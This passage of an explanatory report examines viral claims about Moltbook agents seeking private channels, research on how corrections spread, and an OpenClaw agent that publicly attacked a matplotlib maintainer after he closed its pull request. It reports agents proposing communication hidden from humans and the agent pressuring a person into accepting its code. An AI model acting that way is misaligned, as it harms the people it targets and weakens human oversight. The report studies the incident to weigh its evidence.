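The two episodes had different causes. Facebook's bots drifted from English because they were still in training and a private shorthand earned points. The models on Moltbook had finished training, and their posts earned no rewards that would change how they worked. According to Kahn, they probably asked for private channels because a bot is likely to write that on a forum for bots. If the old news stories helped make such requests likely, their false account of the Facebook bots in 2017 influenced the Moltbook posts in 2026.

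Batra's explanation is a plausible inference, but Kahn cites no test of it. The first step is the easiest to believe, because models trained on large parts of the web have probably taken in some of the articles about the story. Dozens of outlets ran it, and much of the coverage stayed online. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) still had its original headline in a copy from 2024.

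Showing that the articles affected any particular post is much harder. The same idea could have come from science fiction, Reddit or other Moltbook posts that the agent had just read. A more specific explanation for the best-known post, by eudaemon_0, is its owner's messaging app. A developer could test Batra's idea by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes the 2017 coverage, then having both write hundreds of posts as forum bots. If requests for secret languages were equally common in both sets of posts, the coverage probably wasn't the cause.

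If Batra is right that the models learned the secret-language theme from the 2017 headlines, the Moltbook posts and the 2017 story aren't independent evidence that AI systems keep inventing secret languages. Readers who remember those headlines may still take the posts as confirmation.

Experiments provide independent evidence that AI systems can develop their own codes. Kahn cites several in which agents that had to cooperate invented simple signals, including work that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017, before the Facebook story broke. He thinks agents that learn continuously from working with one another could well develop codes that people would struggle to monitor. Those experiments are a better starting point for investigating that possibility than the Facebook headlines or the Moltbook screenshots.

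## Correcting the record, and how far corrections travel

Snopes, the BBC and BOOM all corrected the story about Facebook's bots, but nobody knows how many people who had read about the shutdown ever saw a correction. Corrections can fail for several reasons. False stories may spread better than true ones. The correction may reach different people, or reach the same people after they have passed the story on. Some people may read it in time and still believe the story. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, and people often quote a result about one as if it also answered the others.

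### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They took stories that six fact-checking sites had investigated and looked for Twitter replies that linked to one of these sites. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and all the retweets of that tweet. The study covers about 126,000 cascades (a cascade is a tweet and its chain of retweets) involving about 3 million people.

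True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. Removing accounts that were probably bots didn't change the main results.

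To find out why, Vosoughi and colleagues sampled the tweets that about 5,000 of these users had seen in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumor. False rumors differed more from those earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to false rumors expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits the idea that people share what is new to them, though the researchers don't claim that novelty causes the retweets.

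The study didn't track how corrections spread, though people often cite it as proof that corrections can't keep up with lies. The researchers used the fact-checks only to find rumors and label them. A "true story" in this data is a rumor that turned out to be true, not an article debunking another rumor.

The results also describe single cascades, so they can mislead readers about how far a whole story spread. Suppose 5,000 people each report an earthquake in their own words and get two retweets, while one person posts a hoax and gets 10,000. The earthquake has involved 15,000 people and the hoax 10,001, yet no earthquake cascade includes more than three people. Something similar may have happened on Twitter, since a larger share of true rumors than false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades.

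Fact-checkers also don't pick rumors at random. To test whether this had distorted the results, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check 13,240 other cascades, and false stories again spread further. But false stories don't always spread further. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found that true ones got more shares per rumor. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), a review of research on X's crowd-written corrections, cites two studies in which posts that contributors had marked as misleading spread less than posts they hadn't.

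Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories on Twitter also had deeper cascades, meaning they passed through more retweets in a row. Larger cascades tend to be deeper, whatever they are about. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories still had larger cascades, so they seem to be more contagious than true stories but to spread in much the same way.

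A moderately more contagious story can be shared by many more people. Suppose each person who shares a story leads to R further shares on average, where R is below 1. The average number of people who share it is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is 0.5, the average is 2 people. If a false story is 70% more contagious, R is 0.85 and the average is 6.7 people, more than three times as many.

### Whether a correction reaches the same people

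Comparing the reach of a false post with the reach of its correction doesn't show how many people the correction helped. If 100,000 people see a fake screenshot and 50,000 see a correction, the number who see both depends on how the correction spreads.

| How the correction travels | People who see both | Share of the screenshot's audience |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a random 50,000 of the platform's 10 million users | 500 | 0.5% |
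| It spreads among accounts with partly the same followers | 10,000 | 10% |
| The platform attaches it to the screenshot after half the audience has seen it | 50,000 | 50% |

In the first case, 49,500 people read a correction to something they never saw. They may still get the general impression that stories about AI agents are fake.

The overlap between people who see a viral report and people who see its correction is probably small. People who follow an account that posts alarming screenshots may not follow the skeptic who checks them. Anyone who shared the original has little incentive to share the correction, since that means admitting a mistake. Corrections also usually lack the novelty that helped the original spread, because they often report that little happened.

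Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, found signs that the users who share false stories differ from those who share fact-checks. They collected about three months of tweets, from October 2015 to January 2016, that linked to one of 71 fake-news sites or six fact-checking sites. About 1.29 million tweets linked to fake news and 155,000 to fact-checks, an eightfold gap that is partly due to the choice of sites. But accounts that shared fake news also did so more often, posting an average of 7.5 such tweets each, compared with 2 for accounts that shared fact-checks.

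The most active 1% of fake-news sharers had a much higher ratio of original tweets to retweets than other users. Fake news had dedicated promoters, while fact-checks spread more through ordinary users. Shao and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw both fake news and fact-checks.

### Whether it arrives in time

Shao and colleagues also estimated the delay. They shifted one series of tweets in time until its rises and falls best matched the other's, and found that the fact-checks lagged by about 13 hours. Their abstract gives a typical range of 10–20 hours.

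This result describes total activity across all the sites, not the delay between each false story and its own correction. Some corrections are much faster. Shao and colleagues mention that false reports of flooding at the New York Stock Exchange during Hurricane Sandy were corrected in less than an hour.

X's Community Notes appear on the post itself, so they mostly avoid the problem of a correction reaching a different audience from the original claim. Contributors propose notes and rate them, and X displays a note once enough contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Reaching this agreement takes time, which delays the correction.

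*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how many reposts each post would have received without its note. After a note appeared, reposts grew by 55% less than expected on right-leaning posts and 42% less on left-leaning ones. Posts with a single image, the usual form of a viral screenshot, lost about 300 reposts on average. Notes that appeared sooner had larger effects.

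Across all posts, reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. The ratio of the two, about 0.26, suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared, so even an effective note can come too late to affect most of the sharing.

This may explain why studies of Community Notes seem to disagree. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a test on the platform in which displaying a note cut reposts by up to 34%. The review of crowd-written corrections cites a study by Chuai and colleagues that found a 61% reduction, and another by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. The study that found no effect tested whether introducing the program had reduced engagement overall, so it included the first hours after a post, before a note appears.

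*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that posts labeled misleading get 37% fewer retweets than posts deemed not misleading, but this compares two kinds of posts and doesn't show the effect of adding a note. The same review cites evidence that notes make authors more likely to delete misleading posts, but that notes also draw angrier replies and can bring the corrected account more likes and followers.

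### Whether people change their minds

Even people who read and remember a correction may keep reasoning from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people short reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Readers did this less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

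Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 such studies, with 6,527 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well after a delay, after people had heard the claim several times, or when the claim had come from a credible source. All three are common with a viral story that a famous researcher has shared.

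*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that made believers hold on to a claim more firmly. The common fear that corrections will backfire is so far a poor reason to leave a false story uncorrected.

According to the review of crowd-written corrections, people trusted notes that gave context more than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics. Another experiment it cites found that notes worked better than related news articles against positive rumors, but worse against negative ones. A frightening story about agents might therefore need more than a short note, though the experiment didn't test such stories.

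In these experiments, researchers make sure participants see the correction. Online, its effect also depends on how many people see it. If 10% of the people who saw a screenshot read the correction and 60% of those change their minds, it has corrected 6% of the audience. If the same correction reached 25%, it would correct 15%, more than a perfectly persuasive correction would if it reached 10%.

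### Karpathy's post and his qualification

On 30 January 2026, Andrej Karpathy shared screenshots of the Moltbook post proposing private spaces for agents. He called what was happening on the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" means a rapid acceleration in AI progress.

The first corrections came quickly. Stewart posted the results of his inquiry into the screenshots at 02:26 UTC on 31 January (Friday evening in California), and Karpathy posted a long qualification 73 minutes later. These times come from the identification numbers of their posts on X, which encode the time of posting.

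As Field reported on 3 February, Karpathy wrote that people were accusing him of overhyping Moltbook. He admitted that much of the activity was "garbage" and a lot of it "explicitly prompted and fake". But he maintained that nobody had before connected so many capable agents, about 150,000 at the time, through a shared space. In the same post he conceded that he might be overhyping the site as it was that day, but not large networks of agents in principle.

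When Karpathy qualified his opinion of Moltbook, he didn't mention his screenshots. Anyone who had believed them would have learned that the site contained fake posts, but not whether the screenshots showed one.

The excitement continued after both posts. On 31 January, Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) quoted Karpathy's praise and described the site as "freaking out some of the smartest names in AI". Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk replied to a post by Karpathy that Saturday, "Just the very early stages of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress escapes human control or prediction. Musk's reply was hard to correct because it was a prediction about where AI was heading, and exposing a screenshot as fake wouldn't prove it wrong.

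9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* points readers to a Community Note correcting a viral post that the article had embedded. But nobody seems to have published figures comparing the reach of Karpathy's first post, his qualification and Stewart's findings. X's view counts don't show how many people saw more than one of the posts, though X could calculate the overlap from its own records.

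### The debunking spread too, and grew

Within about ten days, the claim that Moltbook was fake had itself become a popular story, which is evidence against a simple rule that corrections don't spread. This correction had much of the original's appeal, because humans pretending to be bots was a surprising reversal and a famous researcher seemed to have been fooled.

MIT Technology Review gave the debunking much of its authority. Its article on Moltbook first said that the post Karpathy had shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", but the magazine later changed this to "later reported to be fake" and added a note about the source. The new wording is considerably weaker because it relays someone else's report instead of stating as fact that a human wrote the post. Calling the post fake still goes too far, since it very probably existed and an agent may have written it.

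Other outlets kept the first version or made it stronger:

- Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) kept the original sentence and put in its headline that the viral posts were "human-written, not AI". It also quoted Gaurav Sen, the chief executive of InterviewReady, who wrote on X that the magazine had "confirmed" that posts on Moltbook were fake.
- NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots, Turn Out To Be Fake* reported that humans had written the "most dramatic" posts, including those about taking over humanity. It presented this as one of the magazine's findings, although in Business Today the claim about those posts comes from Sen. An AI-generated summary on the page went further, claiming that Moltbook "had mostly human posts", and gave the launch date as January 2024, two years too early.
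- MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* wrote that the post was "later shown to have been authored by a human", which suggests that someone had produced proof.
- 9to5Mac wrote that Stewart had found the widely cited posts to be fake, although it quoted his own statement that two of the three were linked to people marketing apps.

Some commentators extended the claim from a few posts to the entire site. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 said that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". Santiago Cortes wrote that security researchers' findings "confirm nothing happens on Moltbook that hasn't already been prompted", citing the count of about 17,000 human operators. But that count can't show what the operators told their agents to post.

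In March, *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a passage from the MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling, who works for an AI company, claimed that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true in the sense that people set up the agents and write their instructions, but it is misleading if readers conclude that a person directed each post.

Li's timing study can't support these broad claims either. "Humans wrote the viral posts" makes a better headline than "Nobody has shown who wrote this post", so the weaker but more accurate claim was harder to spread. Like any edit to an old article, the magazine's change also did nothing for people who had already read the article or who saw only another outlet's copy.

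### Was Peter Girnus joking?

Peter Girnus claimed to have written the post Karpathy shared. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reported this as an allegation, saying the post was fake "if what Girnus claims is true". That was sensible, because Girnus regularly writes first-person fiction.

Two fact-checks by Lead Stories describe this habit. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, looked into a March post in which Girnus claimed to have lost a fortune on "eleven properties in the metaverse". Schenk concluded that the story was satire and found similar posts in which Girnus posed as an OpenAI vice president and as the "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at Tim Hortons, a coffee chain. Girnus had also admitted that another post was satire.

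In April, Girnus posed as a producer of the White House Correspondents' Association dinner and claimed that 147 bottles of wine had disappeared during an evacuation. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that the association's incoming president objected publicly. Girnus replied that the post was "satirical fiction" with a fictional narrator, a format he used regularly.

Neither fact-check covers the Moltbook claim, so they don't prove it was a joke. Girnus is also a real security researcher, and posting on Moltbook by hand was easy. But a boast about fooling the world in 20 minutes fits his usual format so well that it was probably satire. It shouldn't count as evidence of who wrote the post unless he produces records to support it.

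A reader who had just learned to distrust the screenshot might easily have believed the confession, because it seemed to come from the skeptical side.

### What makes a correction effective

The evidence favors correcting early and on the original post. Anyone who has shared a doubtful screenshot can add a correction there and also post it separately for followers who have already scrolled past. They are well placed to do this because their followers saw the screenshot, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that people respond better to corrections from the original source. Deleting the post stops further sharing but leaves earlier readers uninformed, so it works best with a new post explaining the mistake.

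It also helps to explain what happened instead of just calling the story false. "The Moltbook post is fake" leaves readers wondering why an agent would ask for privacy. A better correction would be:

The post proposing private channels appeared under the name of an agent whose owner makes a messaging app for agents. Nobody has published the log, so we don't know whether the owner told the agent to write it. The post doesn't show that agents were trying to escape human control.

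This version gives readers another possible explanation, and giving one made corrections more effective in the warehouse experiment. It also limits the correction to what the evidence supports, so it will still be accurate if the log later shows that the agent chose the topic itself.

The *Debunking Handbook 2020*, written by a group of misinformation researchers, recommends starting with the fact, mentioning the false claim once, explaining why it is misleading and then repeating the fact. For an AI screenshot, the explanation can include a link to the original post or the log so that readers can check it themselves.

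When publishers change a claim that other outlets have already repeated, they can also date the change, give both the old and new wording, and email the outlets that quoted the first version. An editor who gets that email could correct the article before thousands more people read it.

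## A full check of one case: the agent that attacked a software maintainer

A correction can also make people doubt something that really happened. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about an AI agent that had attacked a software maintainer by name. The article contained invented quotations, and some readers came to doubt the incident itself. There is good evidence that the incident happened, although one important part of the record is missing.

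The maintainer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh puts its downloads at about 130 million a month in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title. People propose changes to the code by sending a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Because coding agents had sent the project many poor contributions, it required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each one.

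In a pull request, crabby-rathbun (2026) proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent wherever this was safe. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun.

| Date in February 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent sends its pull request, and Shambaugh closes it |
| 11 | The agent's blog attacks Shambaugh, and a second post describes the dispute as a war |
| By 12 | The agent apologizes, and Shambaugh publishes his first account |
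| 13 | Ars Technica publishes its article |
| 15 | Ars Technica's editor explains the withdrawal |
| About 17 | The operator comes forward anonymously |
| By 20 | Shambaugh publishes parts of the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md file |

### The post existed

The attack post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and of trying to protect "his little fiefdom". Its web address appears at the end of *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the second post on the agent's blog. The agent also linked to the attack post under the closed pull request, where other people saw it. Willison (2026) described the exchange on 12 February and noticed the crustacean emoji on the account's profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. So the evidence doesn't depend on Shambaugh's word or on a screenshot.

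It is less clear how long the post stayed up. A news summary, *Matplotlib maintainers rebuff AI agent, lock discussion after bot's public attack*, reports that the post later came down, though a copy remained in the site's version history. But after the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote that the post had stayed up after the apology. The version history could settle this, and the answer doesn't affect whether the post existed.

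### An agent very probably wrote it

Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to reconstruct the account's activity and found a continuous 59-hour block, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack post came eight hours in. A person with a chatbot could have produced the post, but would have struggled to keep up that activity for another 51 hours.

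*Two Hours of War* also lists the commands the agent used, some under the heading "Research the target". It records that the agent's first comment contained a bad link, so the agent deleted it and posted another. The account is the agent's own and could be wrong. Readers can check the published comments and blog files against GitHub, but they can't check the research this way, because looking up somebody's history there leaves no public trace.

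The writing style is consistent with the timing, though it would be weak evidence by itself. The agent's posts are full of bold type, lists and short leading questions, while the operator's later statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also has the curly apostrophes that word processors produce, while the agent's posts have straight ones.

Shambaugh estimates a 5% chance that the agent was really a human pretending to be one. To support that possibility, he cites a Tsinghua University study, which he says estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. This seems to be Li's timing study, which doesn't show that humans wrote the posts, so it is no reason to raise the estimate above 5%.

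None of this shows that the agent acted without an order. If the operator had typed "write something harsh about him", the commands, the prose and the 59 hours could all have looked the same. In a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right, and only the operator has offered to describe the prompts.

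### What the operator admitted

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it had access to the site. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

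According to the operator, the agent ran with little day-to-day supervision. It set its own reminders to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects and answer comments. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published, and claimed that after the complaints came in, the only thing they told the agent was "you should act more professional".

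The operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator very probably left out a "not", because the sentence stands between two denials in a passage with little punctuation. A reporter who quoted it accurately could still mislead readers, since taken literally it is a confession.

Even if the statement is true, the operator had invited part of what happened by instructing the agent to blog frequently and to document its "engagement on GitHub". A post about the closed pull request fit those instructions. But those instructions don't explain why the post attacked the maintainer's character instead of just complaining about the decision.

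### What the personality file contributed

The SOUL.md file that the operator shared may explain the agent's behavior. OpenClaw's default file includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." This agent's version opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It later included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", along with instructions to hold strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. An agent with that file in its input could easily treat a rejection as bullying.

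But the attack went against two other lines in the file, "Charm over cruelty" and an "only real rule" that began with "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and a blogger he quotes, Theahura, called it "a very tame configuration". It contained no instructions to cause harm, but it clearly encouraged the agent to argue. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a contrarian character file alone tripled an agent's rate of disagreement.

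Nobody has established whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's mistakes, while other lines read like a model's writing. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and might have picked up ideas there.

In the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, the "Don't stand down" passage has curly apostrophes and the rest has plain ones. By the test he applied to the blog posts, this suggests that a person pasted the passage in. The evidence is weak, because some models also produce curly apostrophes.

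The file could also be incomplete or invented. A later post on the agent's blog, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", contained the same text except for the last several lines. The operator could upload to the blog, so the post doesn't independently confirm the file.

### What each side's record leaves out

The agent's attack post was itself misleading because it left out context. The agent wrote that Shambaugh's closing comment reserved the issue for human contributors, which was roughly the stated reason for the rejection, but it didn't explain why he had reserved it. Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up as an exercise for new programmers than he would have spent making the change. An agent's quick fix would waste that effort.

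After the pull request was closed, the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth having. That can't have been Shambaugh's original reason, but it does weaken the agent's complaint that he had blocked a valuable speed-up, which *Two Hours of War* put at 36%.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who read only the attack post had no way to know about the exercise for beginners.

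On the other side, the biggest gap is the agent's log. Shambaugh has published the account's GitHub activity for anyone to download, but he has no record of what went into the model. A fuller check would need:

- the operator's messages during the eight hours before the attack post;
- dated copies of SOUL.md, especially the version in force that night;
- the name of the model that wrote the post;
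- whatever the agent had read and stored, including anything from Moltbook.

The model companies may have kept some of these requests. But the operator switched between companies, which would make the full sequence harder to reassemble even if they all agreed to help.

### Three readings of the same night

The operator may have ordered the attack, or watched it happen and approved. The operator may instead have written a combative personality file and let the agent act on its own. Or the agent may have needed very little prompting because it had rewritten its own file over time, until attacking a maintainer seemed consistent with it.

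Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a combined 75% to two explanations in which the operator didn't order it. He thinks the truth is somewhere between those two, with the operator supplying some lines, the agent editing others, and nobody paying close attention.

Much of Shambaugh's long list of evidence for 75% shows only that software did the writing. The speed, the prose style and the 59-hour stretch are about as likely with an order from the operator as without one. The evidence on whether there was an order is weaker. The agent carried out no other attacks and apologized, which doesn't fit well with an operator who wanted to cause trouble. It also commented on GitHub that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident. But in the same comment it seemed to describe itself as its own operator, and Shambaugh calls the comment confused. The case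 against an order therefore depends a good deal on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part.

There are reasons to suspect that the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time, kept it running for six days after the attack and has never given a name. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists probably created it. One of his readers, Évelyne, thought the attack was too different from the agent's usual tone to be its own work. *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant* (Rathbun, 2026), dated a day after the attack, is much calmer. It says of people's hostility, "I've learned to sit with that." But the agent could equally have been calmer because it had been told to act more professionally.

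Shambaugh favors the explanations in which nobody ordered the agent to write the post, and that still seems reasonable. An instruction to blog about GitHub, a file full of combative language and an operator who kept telling the agent not to ask are enough to explain the post. In a later interview for Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he conceded that someone may have steered the agent some of the time, but not all of it.

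He has argued that an attack with little prompting would be worse than one somebody ordered. If an agent can start behaving this way by accident, he reasons, people who want this behavior can produce it on purpose, and many agents whose owners mean no harm might start doing it too. That last point depends on how often agents do this by accident, which one case can't show.

Shambaugh also thinks the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the people who might be attacked next. It matters more for preventing attacks. If operators order the attacks, the remedy is to trace and punish the operators. Requiring a person to approve each post would stop most attacks caused by careless setups, but it wouldn't stop an operator who wants the post published.

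### One attack, with no known rate

If the agent acted without an order, this case proves that such an attack can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does. Shambaugh knew of no earlier incident like it, and most agents whose code is rejected presumably do nothing that anyone would write about.

A checker could use his GitHub data to count how many times maintainers turned this agent down and compare that with its one known attack. The count would be small, and the result would apply only to this agent, with its particular file and changing mix of models.

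A better test would start several models at the moment Shambaugh closed the pull request, give each the published SOUL.md, and run each 30 times on a sealed copy of GitHub. Repeating the runs without the "Don't stand down" passage would show how much that passage mattered. The test couldn't recreate the agent's lost notes, but it could show whether a file like this often leads to personal attacks.

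The Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave this incident 8 out of 9, its highest score, based on a language model's reading of a post on X and the evidence attached to it. The score doesn't mean that the Centre had the agent's log or had ruled out an order from the operator. The post probably drew on Shambaugh's own account, and if so, the score doesn't independently confirm that account.

### What the coverage added

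News reports differed most in how confidently they presented the agent as acting alone. The AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* page lists the post as "allegedly" the agent's. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported as fact that the bot had "retaliated". Malik, in *When AI Fights Back*, went furthest: "No human told it to do this. No human approved it." Shambaugh himself puts the chance of that at only 75%. But the summary at the top of each of his posts says without qualification that the agent acted "autonomously", so someone who reads only the summary will be more certain than he is.

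He also warns of "blackmail threats" in his summary. Blackmail normally means threatening to reveal something unless the victim gives in. The agent tried to shame him into accepting its code, but it published its accusations straight away, so "public attack" describes the incident better.

Some retellings changed basic facts:

- *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* (2026) gave matplotlib 1.3 billion downloads a month, ten times Shambaugh's figure.
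- *An AI Published a Hit Piece on the Developer* (2026) credited the detail about "five to ten word replies" to Shambaugh's review of the agent's activity logs. He had no such logs, and the phrase comes from the operator. The same article, dated nine days after the attack, said he had spent months on his investigation.
- Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026) turned the agent into the victim's own personal assistant, named Sham, which had published the attack on his own blog.

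The error about the logs is the most damaging of these, because it makes an anonymous person's claim look independently confirmed.

### The article that Ars Technica withdrew

Ars Technica's article quoted Shambaugh as warning that AI agents could look people up, then write and post large numbers of tailored stories about them. Shambaugh had never written the quoted sentences, and the site hadn't contacted him. The invented quotes were so close to his real views that an editor checking only for plausibility would have let them through. Searching his blog for any one of the sentences would have exposed them.

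Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published on 15 February, admitted that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The site had reviewed recent work and found no further cases. Shambaugh guesses that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs from collecting its text, and made up quotations instead. Ars Technica's senior AI reporter apologized and took responsibility, and Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later confirmed that the site had fired him.

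The date of the withdrawal also changed in the retelling. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Ars Technica removed the article two days after publication. But a reader of Shambaugh's blog copied out a message from an Ars Technica staff member saying, on the Friday of publication, that the site had already pulled it. TheWrap may have mistaken the date of the editor's note for the date of the removal.

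The invented quotations didn't make the rest of the article false. The copy preserved in *ars whoopsie* describes commenters trying to trick the agent with silly instructions before a maintainer locked the discussion, and the news summary of the dispute also reports the lock. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly why it had withdrawn the article, because some people had taken the withdrawal to mean that the facts of the incident were wrong. His request was sensible, because a notice explaining that the quotations were invented but the agent's post is real, with a link to the post, would correct the error without making readers doubt the incident.

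### The verdict

In February 2026, matplotlib closed a pull request from an account named crabby-rathbun. By the next day, a post attacking Scott Shambaugh had appeared on the account's blog, and Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to him that he never wrote. An OpenClaw agent very probably wrote and published the attack. Probably, though less certainly, nobody ordered the post or read it first, and a combative personality file and an instruction to blog about GitHub made it more likely. It is unknown what the operator told the agent that night, who wrote the most combative lines in the file, which model produced the post, and how often other agents would do the same after a rejection. The operator's log and dated copies of the file could resolve most of these questions, but even a rough answer to the last would require repeated runs.
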